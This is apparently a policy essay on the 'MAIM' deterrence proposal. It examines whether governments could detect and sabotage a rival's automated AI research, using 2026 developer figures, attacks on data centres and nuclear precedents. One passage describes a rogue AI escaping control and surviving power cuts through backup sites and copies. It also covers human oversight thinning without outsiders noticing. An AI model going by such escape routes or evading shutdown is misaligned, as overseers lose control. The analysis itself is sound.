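Computing power is also an incomplete guide to progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost considerably less than the leading American ones and needed much less infrastructure. Its developers credited much of this to better algorithms. Arnold quotes a report in The Cipher Brief, an intelligence and security publication, that senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. He concludes that intelligence agencies should not only count chips and data centres but also follow new algorithms, new model architectures, more efficient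 ways of learning from data, talent and energy.

The correlation that Hendrycks and his co-authors cite does not remove this worry. It describes many models over many years, but a rival government has to worry about exceptions. A recursion might well be one, because automated researchers would spend much of their effort looking for better algorithms, so capability could climb steeply while the number of chips hardly changed.

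### What spies could add

Satellite images cannot reveal algorithms, so a government that wants to follow work on them needs spies. Hendrycks and colleagues think spying on most AI companies would be easy, requiring only an undisclosed flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, the messaging service many offices use.

Arnold agrees that security at Western laboratories is shockingly lax, but he thinks this leaves China better placed to spy than the United States. At least a dozen American laboratories develop frontier models, some of them at several sites, and a few more work in allied countries. Chinese intelligence therefore has a lot to watch, but most of it is poorly guarded. American intelligence can study the many models that Chinese companies release openly, but would find the companies harder to infiltrate because they have close ties to a government that can watch its own citizens with few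 restrictions.

MAIM's proponents mostly have in mind a case where the United States leads and China considers sabotage. This case favours the first premise, because the United States is easier to observe than China. If China pulled ahead, Washington would have to judge the danger with less information.

The political scientist Iskander Rehman, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, suggests that even a foreign agency that had thoroughly penetrated the Pentagon might learn little about American progress in AI. Private companies lead that work, and Rehman reports concern that crucial advances in military technology could happen without the US government's knowledge.

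Spying can also cause the escalation it is supposed to prevent. The same access that lets an agency follow a laboratory's progress also lets it copy the laboratory's secrets, and Arnold doubts that either side would accept this for the sake of stability. A company that found foreign hackers in its network could not easily tell whether they had come to watch, steal or prepare sabotage.

He also expects disinformation. The more a leader feared sabotage, the more reason it would have to appear less advanced than it was, and AI could help it fabricate the evidence. Rivals would know this, and might stop believing reassuring evidence even when it was true.

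### No launch to detect

Rehman uses the term "threshold observability" for the ability to see when a competitor reaches a decisive point. In the days and weeks after the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters. Some senior American officials still refused to believe that their nuclear monopoly had ended until they saw corroborating intelligence.

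Rehman expects no equivalent of the paper filters for detecting superintelligence. Neither side is likely to have good enough intelligence to tell when a rival has reached the threshold, or when AI systems have really begun to improve themselves. Governments would probably accept that the threshold had been crossed only gradually, and more slowly still if the new system did not match people's idea of a superior mind. Rehman's other precedent is Sputnik, the satellite whose 1957 launch showed Americans how badly they had misjudged Soviet technology.

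Sensors can record the moment a missile leaves its silo, but Wildeford and Delaney objected that AI improves in small steps, most of which look like ordinary product development. Abecassis compares a state that advanced this way to an aggressor that uses "salami slicing", taking a little at a time. He expects the help that AI gives to AI researchers to increase smoothly, without a jump that an outsider could point to. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a Hyperdimensional essay on the automation of AI research, similarly predicts that the change probably won't come as one recognisable event and that nearly all of it will happen out of public view.

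A government also can't rely on what developers know about their own systems. Abecassis notes that companies have been unable to predict how good their next model will be at a specific skill, such as finding flaws in software. A finished model can also improve considerably through further training, or through added software that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. A spy who stole a company's test results would learn what the model could do when tested, which might be much less than it could do a few months later.

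### The proposed line and the evidence of 2026

Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, suggest an intelligence recursion as a possible red line. The recursion must be fully autonomous, so research in which AI only assists does not count. In a post that Abecassis quotes, Hendrycks gave the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated research, and predicted that the recursion would take months and "be discernible and disruptable through sabotage". By late 2026, two leading American developers had published enough about their own work to test how discernible this line is.

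Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has the more direct measure. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the company rated its research tasks on a scale devised by the research institute Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3 the AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. In August 2026 Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and more than 90 per cent of the work had reached AL3 or higher. Nothing the company measured had reached AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that a system at that level would find a problem, decide what to do about it, build and test a solution, and put it into use by itself.

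In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that researchers rarely used agents for high-level planning, and that the company says it does not know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely. In November, OpenAI published a second instalment of *Research acceleration*, with success rates for tasks that agents complete on their own.

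| What the developer measured | Earlier in 2026 | Latest figure | Caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) | A human still supervises |
| OpenAI agents' success on tasks of 2–4 human hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) | Staff may have changed which tasks they hand over |
| OpenAI agents' success on tasks of 4–8 human hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) | The same |

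The agents succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts at monitoring training runs, but in only 25 per cent of attempts at writing the code that runs finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of those working on the first stage of training had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, Codex. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

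On the strict definition, neither company had crossed the line when it published these figures, and a rival that trusted the figures could conclude this with some confidence. This is a point in favour of Hendrycks's red line, which is clearer on paper than something like "AGI".

A rival would find it much harder to tell when a company had crossed the line from AL4 to AL5. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, so the fleet of thousands in Hendrycks's example already exists, though without full automation. The two levels differ in what the human supervisor does, and supervision can weaken without any change that an outsider would notice. A supervisor who carefully checks each experiment may begin to check one in ten, and later approve whatever the agents propose. A company that wanted to appear to stay at AL4 could keep a supervisor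 in name indefinitely.

The best evidence of an attempt is inside the companies. The summary of Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* begins "Today, the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs", and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that public benchmarks cannot reveal how much AI is speeding up its own development. Anthropic compiled its index from internal records, including Slack messages. Hendrycks and his co-authors think a competent intelligence service could read such records, so a rival might be able to make a similar estimate without the company's help.

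A rival would still have to work out what the estimate meant. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes Anthropic's reading of its own data. Anthropic had estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would require a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. The researcher guesses that progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast, and that a fortyfold gain would do far more. If informed people in the same field can disagree this much about a published figure, two intelligence analysts with the same stolen documents could reach opposite conclusions about how close the company was to a recursion.

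Rivals could not reliably tell from finished models either. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that, on OpenAI's version of an index of AI capability, frontier models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI, which created the index, put the rate at 14 points a year since late 2024. A rival who saw only these numbers would notice a modest acceleration at most, though the use of agents inside OpenAI had grown rapidly. Either the agents were not yet speeding up research much, or the gains had not yet reached the models being compared. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that the rise in measurable research activity does not by itself establish faster scientific progress.

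### Whether the line has to be sharp

Hendrycks and Khoja defend ambiguous red lines by pointing to cyberattacks on infrastructure and to the law, which constrains people effectively with terms that nobody defines exactly, such as "reasonable". Tax law is one of the few areas that avoids such terms, and they consider it particularly fragile. But they accept that a line can be too vague, and say a threat to respond to "AGI" would not usefully guide anyone. States could start with a rough line and clarify it in regular talks.

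As the reply says, a leader need not know exactly where the line is, and uncertainty may even make a cautious leader stop well short of it. But the comparisons cover only uncertainty about what counts as a violation. When a cyberattack blacks out a city, everybody knows that something has happened, and the doubt is about how the victim will respond. A court deciding whether a driver took reasonable care has witnesses and a damaged car. With a recursion, the rival may not know that anything has happened. A leader who expects to go unseen has less reason to be cautious, however severe the threatened response.

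Abecassis proposes an earlier line, at activities that outsiders can observe. Governments could threaten to act against the manufacture of advanced chips, or against large concentrations of them in data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja leave room for something similar when they say that better transparency would let states commit to earlier lines with wider safety margins. But an early line stops a great deal of harmless work, and Abecassis concedes that his would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. A line that caught only dangerous projects would avoid this, but governments could not see when it was crossed.

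### How many weeks a rival would have

Another disadvantage of the recursion is that it comes late. Abecassis says the distance between acceptable use, such as AI that writes software by itself, and a decisive advantage is extremely short. A recursion might run too quickly for anyone to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja take him to mean days to weeks. They answer that, in most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time.

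Evidence from 2026 gives some support to the slower estimate. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI expects that hard-to-automate tasks could slow progress as they take up more of its researchers' time, and that computing power could become a tighter limit once other obstacles are gone. Its agents still did poorly at several necessary parts of the work in October. These obstacles make a recursion lasting only days seem unlikely with 2026 systems. A recursion that starts with much better systems is harder to judge, because it would start only after AI had learned to do the difficult tasks.

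Suppose, purely for illustration, that a rival needs 3 weeks to detect unusual activity, 6 weeks to assess whether it is a recursion, and 4 weeks to decide on sabotage and prepare it. The rival can then act 13 weeks after the recursion begins. If the recursion takes 52 weeks to produce a superintelligence, the rival has 39 weeks to spare. If it takes 10 weeks, the rival is ready 3 weeks too late.

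Whether the first premise holds therefore depends on whether the response is shorter than the recursion, and a government can shorten its response. The growing use of AI in research gives it a long general warning, so it could choose its targets and gain access to their networks well before any recursion began. If this cut decision and preparation from 4 weeks to 1, the response would take 10 weeks. The fast recursion takes just as long, so the sabotage would still come too late to prevent anything.

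Skipping the assessment would save more time. With the original 4 weeks of preparation, the rival could then act after 7 weeks, with 3 to spare, but it would make many more mistakes. Suppose that one suspicious project in twenty is a real recursion, and that hurried analysts raise the alarm over 90 per cent of the real ones and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Correct alarms then occur in 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 of all suspicious projects and false alarms in 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, so only about 32 per cent of alarms are correct.

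A frightened government might attack anyway. Arnold describes the choice between waiting for clearer information and accepting the consequences of an attack because domination would be worse. If a government thinks domination would be five times as bad for it as attacking, and expects the attack to work, it does better to attack whenever the chance that the alarm is genuine exceeds one in five. At 32 per cent it would attack, knowing that the project was probably harmless. Arnold fears that both sides would reason this way, and that each would expect the other to attack at the first sign of a breakthrough and want to attack first.

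Even a slow recursion would put a rival far behind before it could act. Hendrycks and colleagues calculate that a recursion that made research only ten times faster would fit a decade of AI development into a year. At that speed, the leader would make two and a half years of ordinary progress in the 13 weeks before its rival could act. A rival that started six months behind and continued at the old pace would then be nearly three years behind. Stopping the recursion then would prevent further gains, but the leader would keep the models it had already made unless the attack destroyed every copy.

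## Could an attack stop the project, and for how long?

Detecting a bid for dominance in time helps a rival only if it can stop the bid. An attacker can wreck an AI project's buildings and chips, but the trained models, algorithms and knowledge of its staff can survive the loss of any one building. How long an attack delays the project depends on how much of its hardware stops working and how soon the developer finds a substitute.

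### Large targets and fragile supplies

Much of the hardware for the most advanced AI sits in a small number of very large sites, and anyone can look up where they are. Epoch AI tracks them through satellite images, building permits and company announcements. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle as the largest in November 2026, with computing hardware that could draw about 1,037 megawatts (MW). The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, came second with 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene third with 824 MW. About four in five of these outside estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the real figure for New Carlisle could easily be between 740 and 1,450 MW. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,260 MW in 2028.

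Large data centres have little protection against armed force. Their guards, fences and cameras are meant to keep out intruders and cannot stop a missile. Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, said in AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) that data centres are massive and hard to hide.

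The supply chain is exposed too. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including researchers at the leading laboratories and former government hackers, and visited data centres with former special forces soldiers. They found that American data centres rely on key components made in China, many of which a hostile government could compromise for spying or sabotage, and that Taiwan makes and packages most AI chips. Moving these supply chains to the United States would take years. Laboratory staff also told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher described a running joke that their company was "the leading Chinese AI lab", since China was probably spying on everything it did.

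The Harrises want Washington to build a secure national project, so they have a reason to stress how bad security is, and much of their evidence comes from unnamed sources. They also wrote in April 2025, and security may have improved since. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who want American companies to stay open to foreign spying, agree that security is poor. Since the two groups agree on this despite making opposite recommendations, they are probably right.

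Hendrycks and colleagues also class preparing cyberattacks on AI data centres as a "tame" problem, one with clear boundaries and clear criteria for success. They list deciding when to use such attacks as a "wicked" problem, which lacks both. The "tame" label seems right for the technical task of making a data centre malfunction. But a malfunction would not necessarily set the project back by a useful amount, because the delay depends mostly on what the developer does next.

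### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

Iranian drone strikes in early March 2026 provide some evidence of what happens when a state attacks commercial data centres. The United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran in February, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. Its drones directly hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division. Another drone landed close enough to a third, in Bahrain, to damage it. The strikes damaged buildings and disrupted their power, and water from firefighting caused further damage.

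On 3 March, AWS first estimated that it needed "at least a day" to restore power and connectivity fully, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026). In April, damage to a second part of the Bahrain operation took all of it offline. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that on 15 September the company announced it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones and said it would next update customers on Bahrain in early 2027. More than six months after the first strikes, it could give no date for restoring service in either country.

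AWS had planned for smaller failures. It groups its data centres into regions, each with at least three separate zones no more than 100 kilometres apart, so that customers' work can continue when one zone fails. Chapple told AP that losing a single data centre hardly matters, but that losing several in one zone could leave too little capacity for all the work. In Bahrain the damage reached several zones, which was more than the system could absorb. Nearby spare capacity protects against a fire or a power cut, but an attacker can target it too.

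Most of Amazon's customers had moved to other regions before the company gave up on the data, so most of the work done at the sites continued elsewhere while they were out of action for half a year or more. An AI developer with large data centres in several places would resemble those customers, while one that depended on a single campus would resemble a customer whose only copy of its data was in Bahrain.

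The Gulf strikes are an imperfect guide to an attack on a leading AI project. The sites ran general cloud services, and the fighting never quite ended, so Amazon had little reason to restore them quickly. A developer whose site was hit once in peacetime would try much harder to restore it, with its government's help. But a site that trains frontier models holds far more expensive hardware in one place.

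The strikes also did not stop other companies from building AI data centres in the same region. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reported in late October that construction on more than $100 billion of large projects had generally continued, although insurance had become much more expensive and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz had caused some delays.

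### Moving the work elsewhere

A developer that loses its largest data centre can fall back on its next largest. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A developer that lost a record-sized site and fell back on one half as large would have as much capacity as the record site of seven months earlier. With a site a quarter as large, it would be set back fourteen months. These figures apply only to the hardware available for one large training run. The developer would still have its models and algorithms, so its research would be set back less.

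The project might also borrow capacity from other companies. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1, an earlier record-holder, and Anthropic as its user, so developers already work in data centres that other AI companies own. A government that thought the project vital could presumably press other companies to make room for it. To prevent this, an attacker would have to hit many sites belonging to several companies, a much bigger undertaking than disabling one.

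Rebuilding can be quick when chips are available. Colossus 1 grew from the equivalent of about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in September 2024 to 200,000 in February 2025. Starting again on new land could take much longer because of electricity. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) reports that about 2,300 gigawatts of projects are waiting to connect to the American grid, and new AI campuses can wait years. A developer that rebuilt on the damaged site would probably keep its connection. Its main difficulty would then be replacing the chips, and this is where the dependence on Taiwan matters most.

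A more cautious developer might spread its work across several sites before anyone attacks. Wildeford and Delaney argue that cloud computing, decentralised training and work on algorithms increasingly don't require a central location. But The National reports that large training runs work best when the chips are close together, so splitting a run between sites can reduce performance, and that every additional site needs its own grid connection, cooling and backup generators.

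Whether dispersal is worthwhile depends largely on how much performance a developer would lose, and there is no good public figure for this. Suppose, for illustration, that a dispersed project runs a fifth more slowly, losing about 2.4 months of progress over a year. If a successful attack would set a concentrated project back 8 months, and dispersal would prevent that loss entirely, dispersing loses less time on average whenever the leader thinks the chance of such an attack that year is above 30 per cent. A leader that took the threat of sabotage seriously might therefore disperse its project and carry on.

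An intelligence recursion may be better suited than ordinary training to being spread across several sites. Many AI systems doing research can work in separate places, as human researchers do, although their experiments and training runs still need large clusters of chips.

### Cutting the power, and the problem of copies

A rival might try to cut off data centres' electricity instead of attacking them directly. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University report by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), examines the related question of whether American authorities could cut the power to an AI system that had escaped the control of the people running it. It concludes that officials could not do so quickly and lawfully.

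Several of their reasons are legal and would not hinder a foreign saboteur, but the physical ones would. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. An AI system can also run on sites its developer does not control or outside the country. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run a system are smaller, less visible and more numerous than those that could have trained it.

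Backup power lasts only as long as a site's fuel or batteries, so a long blackout would still do damage. A short blackout, such as a cyberattack on the grid might cause, may achieve little. In the Gulf, the damage was to the data centres themselves, including their power-delivery equipment, and it lasted far longer.

A saboteur that acts early has an easier task than the authorities in the Brown report, who must stop every running copy of a dangerous system. The saboteur only has to prevent the next system from being finished, so it can concentrate on the few large sites where training takes place. Once the leader has a model that could give it dominance, rivals lose this advantage because they have to find every copy too.

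Copies also limit what an attack can achieve during a training run. A developer can periodically save the run's state elsewhere and resume from the last saved version on other hardware. In the Gulf, the permanent losses were confined to data that customers had stored nowhere else. Covert sabotage can get around these backups if no one notices it, because the saved versions are then spoiled too.

### Burying and hiding

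After the March strikes, Emirati officials began to reconsider a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus near Abu Dhabi, according to six people familiar with the matter cited in Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The original plan put everything on one 26-square-kilometre site. The new one will probably be a network of data centres across the country, with air defences, blast-resistant concrete, and spare power and cooling. Officials are considering building some of it underground and putting the most sensitive data inside mountains.

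The redesign takes time and money, but Reuters could not establish how it would affect costs or completion dates. The first phase alone, of 1 gigawatt, costs $30 billion. It will go ahead at the original site with some changes to protect it from air attack, and the redesign mainly affects later phases. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned.

Operators in the United States, China and Europe already run some data centres in disused mines, bunkers and caves. A gigawatt campus is much harder to bury because its chips give off so much heat. Harris and Harris say essential infrastructure takes years to obtain and developers cannot add security at the end. A state that began to harden its project only after the first attack would therefore remain vulnerable for some time. The digging would also be visible and might alarm a rival.

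Hiding a large site seems even less promising. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map that claimed to show where the first phase of the UAE campus was under construction. Two sources confirmed to Reuters that the site was near an air base, a location that had not been public. If Iran could find this site, the United States and China can surely find each other's large sites.

Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centres that will draw less than about 100 MW, and warns that they are harder to find. The hardware at New Carlisle would fit into eleven sites below that size. An intelligence service has better sources than Epoch AI, but it would have to find most of the eleven and work out that they belonged to the same project. Splitting the hardware this way would reduce performance, so a state is more likely to hide a reserve than its main effort.

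### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

No government is known to have tried to stop a rival's frontier AI project by force, but several have attacked nuclear programmes. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps counted 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Most were wartime attacks, such as the Allied raids on German facilities and the American bombing of Iraq in 1991. Only two came in peacetime, both by Israel, which destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and Syria's al-Kibar reactor in 2007.

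The peacetime attacks modestly delayed the nuclear programmes. The wartime attacks were less effective, often because the attackers missed or did not know where the important sites were. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) explains that Israel succeeded in Iraq and Syria because each country had concentrated its facilities in one place. Some strikes also frightened off foreign suppliers, as when France refused to help Iraq's programme after the Osirak raid.

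Osirak is also the best-known case of a strike that may have backfired. Amos Yadlin, arguing for an attack on Iran, wrote that the Iraqi and Syrian programmes never fully resumed after Israel destroyed their reactors. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* disputes this, citing work by Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, Dan Reiter and Richard Betts showing that the Osirak raid convinced Iraq's leaders they needed a deterrent. Braut-Hegghammer, who traced the Iraqi programme before and after 1981, found that the raid set off a far more focused and determined effort to get a bomb. Iraq was nearly able to build one when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted that effort.

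Iraq still had no bomb ten years after the raid, as the raid's defenders can point out, but the raid alone does not explain this, because another war intervened. Whether Iraq would have had a bomb sooner without the attack depends on how serious its programme was in 1981, and according to Braut-Hegghammer it was not very serious.

Covert sabotage has a shorter record. Stuxnet, malware that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked roughly a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant before security researchers discovered it in 2010. Iran replaced the machines and went on enriching uranium. Estimates of the delay range from very little to a year or two.

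In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps expected that bombing Iran would probably not work, because it had spread out its facilities, might have secret ones, and had enough trained people to rebuild quickly. The United States and Israel bombed it anyway in June 2025, and were at war with it again in February 2026. In November 2026, according to The New Arab's *US says thwarted Iranian drone attack on Bahrain*, the International Atomic Energy Agency was "increasingly concerned" about an underground enrichment plant at Isfahan that its inspectors had not visited since the June 2025 strikes. Seventeen months after those strikes, outsiders could not say with confidence how far they had set Iran back. An attack can also make a programme harder to monitor, which would be a serious problem for a rival that relied on inspections to tell dangerous AI projects from harmless ones.

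The record of attacks on nuclear programmes is hard to apply to AI projects. A nuclear programme has to produce enriched uranium or plutonium again if its stockpile is destroyed, while an AI developer can restore its models from copies. This suggests that AI projects would recover faster. But a modest delay can matter more in a race, because an AI leader set back two years has probably lost its lead, while a nuclear programme delayed that long still produces a bomb.

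The loss of foreign suppliers would also be less of a problem for a leading AI power than it was for Iraq. Taiwan and the American chip designers would be very unlikely to stop selling to the United States because of an attack on one of its data centres, and China already makes some AI chips of its own.

Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding about timing is more worrying for MAIM. The attacks that worked came well before the target was close to a bomb. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose a recursion as the red line, but that comes late, after the leader has had years to build spare sites and make copies. If the pattern holds for AI, sabotage will work best before a bid for dominance has clearly begun, when a government would also find it hardest to justify.

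### How much delay is enough

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leader is six months ahead, an attack delays its project by *D* months, and the rival keeps working at the same pace. The lead is then 6 − *D* months. To hold the leader's project where it is for 24 months, the rival needs attacks that add up to 24 months of delay.

| Delay from one attack | Leader's position afterwards | Attacks needed for a 24-month hold |
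|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4 months ahead | 12 |
| 4 months | 2 months ahead | 6 |
| 6 months | Level | 4 |
| 8 months | 2 months behind | 3 |

An attack that delays the leader by four months leaves it in front, and the rival would have to repeat the attack every four months for two years. A delay of eight months puts the rival ahead, which gives the victim the same reasons to strike back that the rival had for attacking. If the aim is to keep a balance, the delay has to be about as long as the lead, and the attacker has to estimate both.

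Predicting the delay would be difficult even with good intelligence. Suppose that progress is proportional to computing power and that a wrecked site takes ten months to replace. Losing a site that provides 40 per cent of the project's computing power would set the project back four months, and losing one that provides 80 per cent would set it back eight. The same attack could therefore leave the leader ahead or behind, depending on how much spare capacity it had elsewhere, which a developer has good reason to keep secret.

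Repeated attacks would also become less effective as the developer learned from them. If the first attack caused a four-month delay and each later one caused three-quarters of the delay before it, the total would be 4 + 3 + 2.25 and so on, which never exceeds 16 months however many attacks there were. To reach 24 months, each attack would have to cause more than five-sixths of the previous delay. The rival could avoid this decline only by finding new methods faster than the developer could defend against the old ones.

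The six-month lead in these examples matches Wildeford and Delaney's 2025 estimate of how far Chinese AI capabilities trailed American ones, but that estimate is now more than a year old. A more recent comparison, of hardware, comes from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which introduces a November 2026 report on a Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. The site's computing capacity is about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's. If the capacity of the largest data centre doubles every seven months, it takes about 27 months to grow by that factor of about 14. This compares the size of two sites and doesn't measure how good the models are. A company can do well with much less hardware, as DeepSeek did with R1.

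If the gap between models is small, a modest attack on the leader could close it. But if the Horinger figure for the hardware gap is right, China would rebuild far more slowly than the United States after an exchange of attacks, and the United States would regain its lead within a few rounds.

The gap between American developers matters too, and it seems to be narrow. Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta and Meta's Prometheus have each held Epoch AI's record for the largest site. If the leading American developer is six months ahead of China and the second is five months ahead, an attack that delays the first by eight months puts that company behind China but leaves the United States five months ahead. To slow the country down, a rival would have to attack several companies at about the same time. Sabotage therefore works better against a single national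 project, like the one the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended in 2024, than against a competitive industry.

The longer a rival waits to attack, the less an attack helps it. Thirteen weeks of fast recursion could give the project a lead of nearly three years, and an attack that then delayed the project by eight months would still leave the rival more than two years behind.

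### Stealing the model instead

A rival could close the gap without destroying anything by stealing the leader's model weights. Wildeford and Delaney thought in 2025 that China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to, although they added that AI might change the balance between cyberattack and defence. A successful theft immediately cuts the gap between the two sides' best models from six months to zero. The victim may not discover it, and the thief, unlike a saboteur, does not have to guess how much damage to do.

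Theft suits a rival with less computing power. Running a model takes far less of it than training one, so a country that could not have trained the model may well be able to run it, though not on the same scale. If Chinese developers had 7 per cent of the leader's computing capacity, they could run only about a fourteenth as many copies. Where AI systems do the research, the side with more copies will pull ahead again, so the thief would have to keep stealing. Repeated theft is easier than six successful attacks if a spy or a software flaw gives lasting access, but much harder if the developer finds the leak after the first theft.

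Stealing a model also does nothing to reduce the danger that its makers might lose control of it. A government that fears being dominated has reason to want its own copy, but one that fears an uncontrollable superintelligence would make the danger worse by stealing the model, because a second group would then be experimenting with the same system, perhaps in more of a hurry. Only sabotage or an agreement would slow the project down.

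A rival could also combine theft with sabotage. National security professionals told Harris and Harris that China might very realistically wait until an American laboratory was noticeably close to superintelligence, steal what it needed to reproduce the work, and then sabotage the laboratory in deniable ways while Chinese companies finished the job. A four-month delay would not close a six-month gap on its own, but if the theft had already closed the gap, the delay would put China four months ahead in its own bid for dominance.

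## Would a rival carry out the threat?

The third premise of the deterrence argument is that a rival government would sabotage a bid for dominance if it detected the bid in time and had the means. It might still do nothing, because the project would belong to a nuclear power, the evidence would be incomplete, and the harm would not yet have happened.

### Why a declining state might fight now

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the standard explanation of preventive war, known as the commitment problem. War destroys lives and wealth, so two states that agree on who would probably win can in principle find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. But sometimes the settlement depends on a rising state's promise not to exploit its strength later, and nothing will hold it to that promise once it is strong. The declining state knows this and may prefer to fight while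 it still has a chance.

Suppose two states compete over something worth 100 a year for ten years. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning all of it, and each loses 100 in the war. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 100 = 400 to each. An even split would give each 500, so both should prefer peace. But suppose that from next year the rising state would win a war 95 per cent of the time. War would then be worth 0.95 × 900 − 100 = 755 to it, compared with 450 from honouring the split, and the declining state would be too weak to enforce the agreement. The most the rising state can credibly offer for peace is therefore this year's whole 100. The declining state expects 400 from fighting now, so it attacks, even though keeping to an even split would have left both better off.

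The bargain fails because power shifts so quickly. If the declining state's chance of victory fell only to 45 per cent by next year, fighting then would still be worth 0.45 × 900 − 100 = 305 to it, and the rising state would have to leave it at least that much. Adding this year's 100 gives it 405, slightly more than it could get by fighting now. A steady AI lead of a few months resembles this slower shift. An intelligence recursion could produce something like the faster shift that makes the bargain fail.

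Delaney expects that China would not trust the United States to respect its sovereignty after achieving dominance, because Washington has sometimes pursued regime change against governments that challenged its core interests. He considers whether the United States could bind itself in advance through its AI models' specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. These could require that the AI not help overthrow foreign governments and that it block any attempt to build a new AI without this rule. This would address the commitment problem, since keeping the promise would no longer depend on a future president's goodwill. But Delaney thinks Washington may not want to restrict itself so much. China would also need some way to confirm that the rule worked and that the United States had no other model without it.

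A dominant United States might leave China alone anyway. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which would almost certainly let a state win any confrontation, from an overwhelming one, which would let it win while losing almost nothing. If the United States had only a decisive advantage, overthrowing the Chinese government might not be worthwhile. It would divert resources from very rapid economic growth and forfeit the gains from trade, and a few surviving Chinese warheads might still reach American cities. This forecast is reasonable, but Chinese leaders would have to risk their state's survival on it.

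The RAND political scientist Karl Mueller finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the race to AGI would feel the kind of strategic desperation that led Japan into a disastrous war in 1941. He makes this comparison in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

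### When a strike would be worth the risk

A simple inequality describes the rival's choice. Let *a* be the chance that the leader's project would yield dominance if nobody interfered, *s* the chance that a strike would stop it, *D* the rival's loss from domination, *r* the chance that the strike would cause a war, and *W* the loss from that war. The rival gains by striking if

*a* × *s* × *D* > *r* × *W*

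Suppose that *a* = 0.3, *s* = 0.5, and the rival considers domination and war equally bad, with *D* = *W* = 100. A strike then avoids an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15. If the chance of war is 0.1, the expected loss from war is 10, and the rival strikes. If the chance is 0.2, the expected loss is 20, and it holds back. The rival therefore strikes only if it puts the risk of war below 15 per cent, but no one can estimate such a risk nearly that precisely.

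A rival deciding whether to strike should count only the risk of war that the strike adds. If the rival already sees a 12 per cent chance of war and a strike would raise that to 20 per cent, the added risk is 8 percentage points and the strike is worthwhile. Similarly, Delaney argues that if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan, further attacks on American soil to damage AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish.

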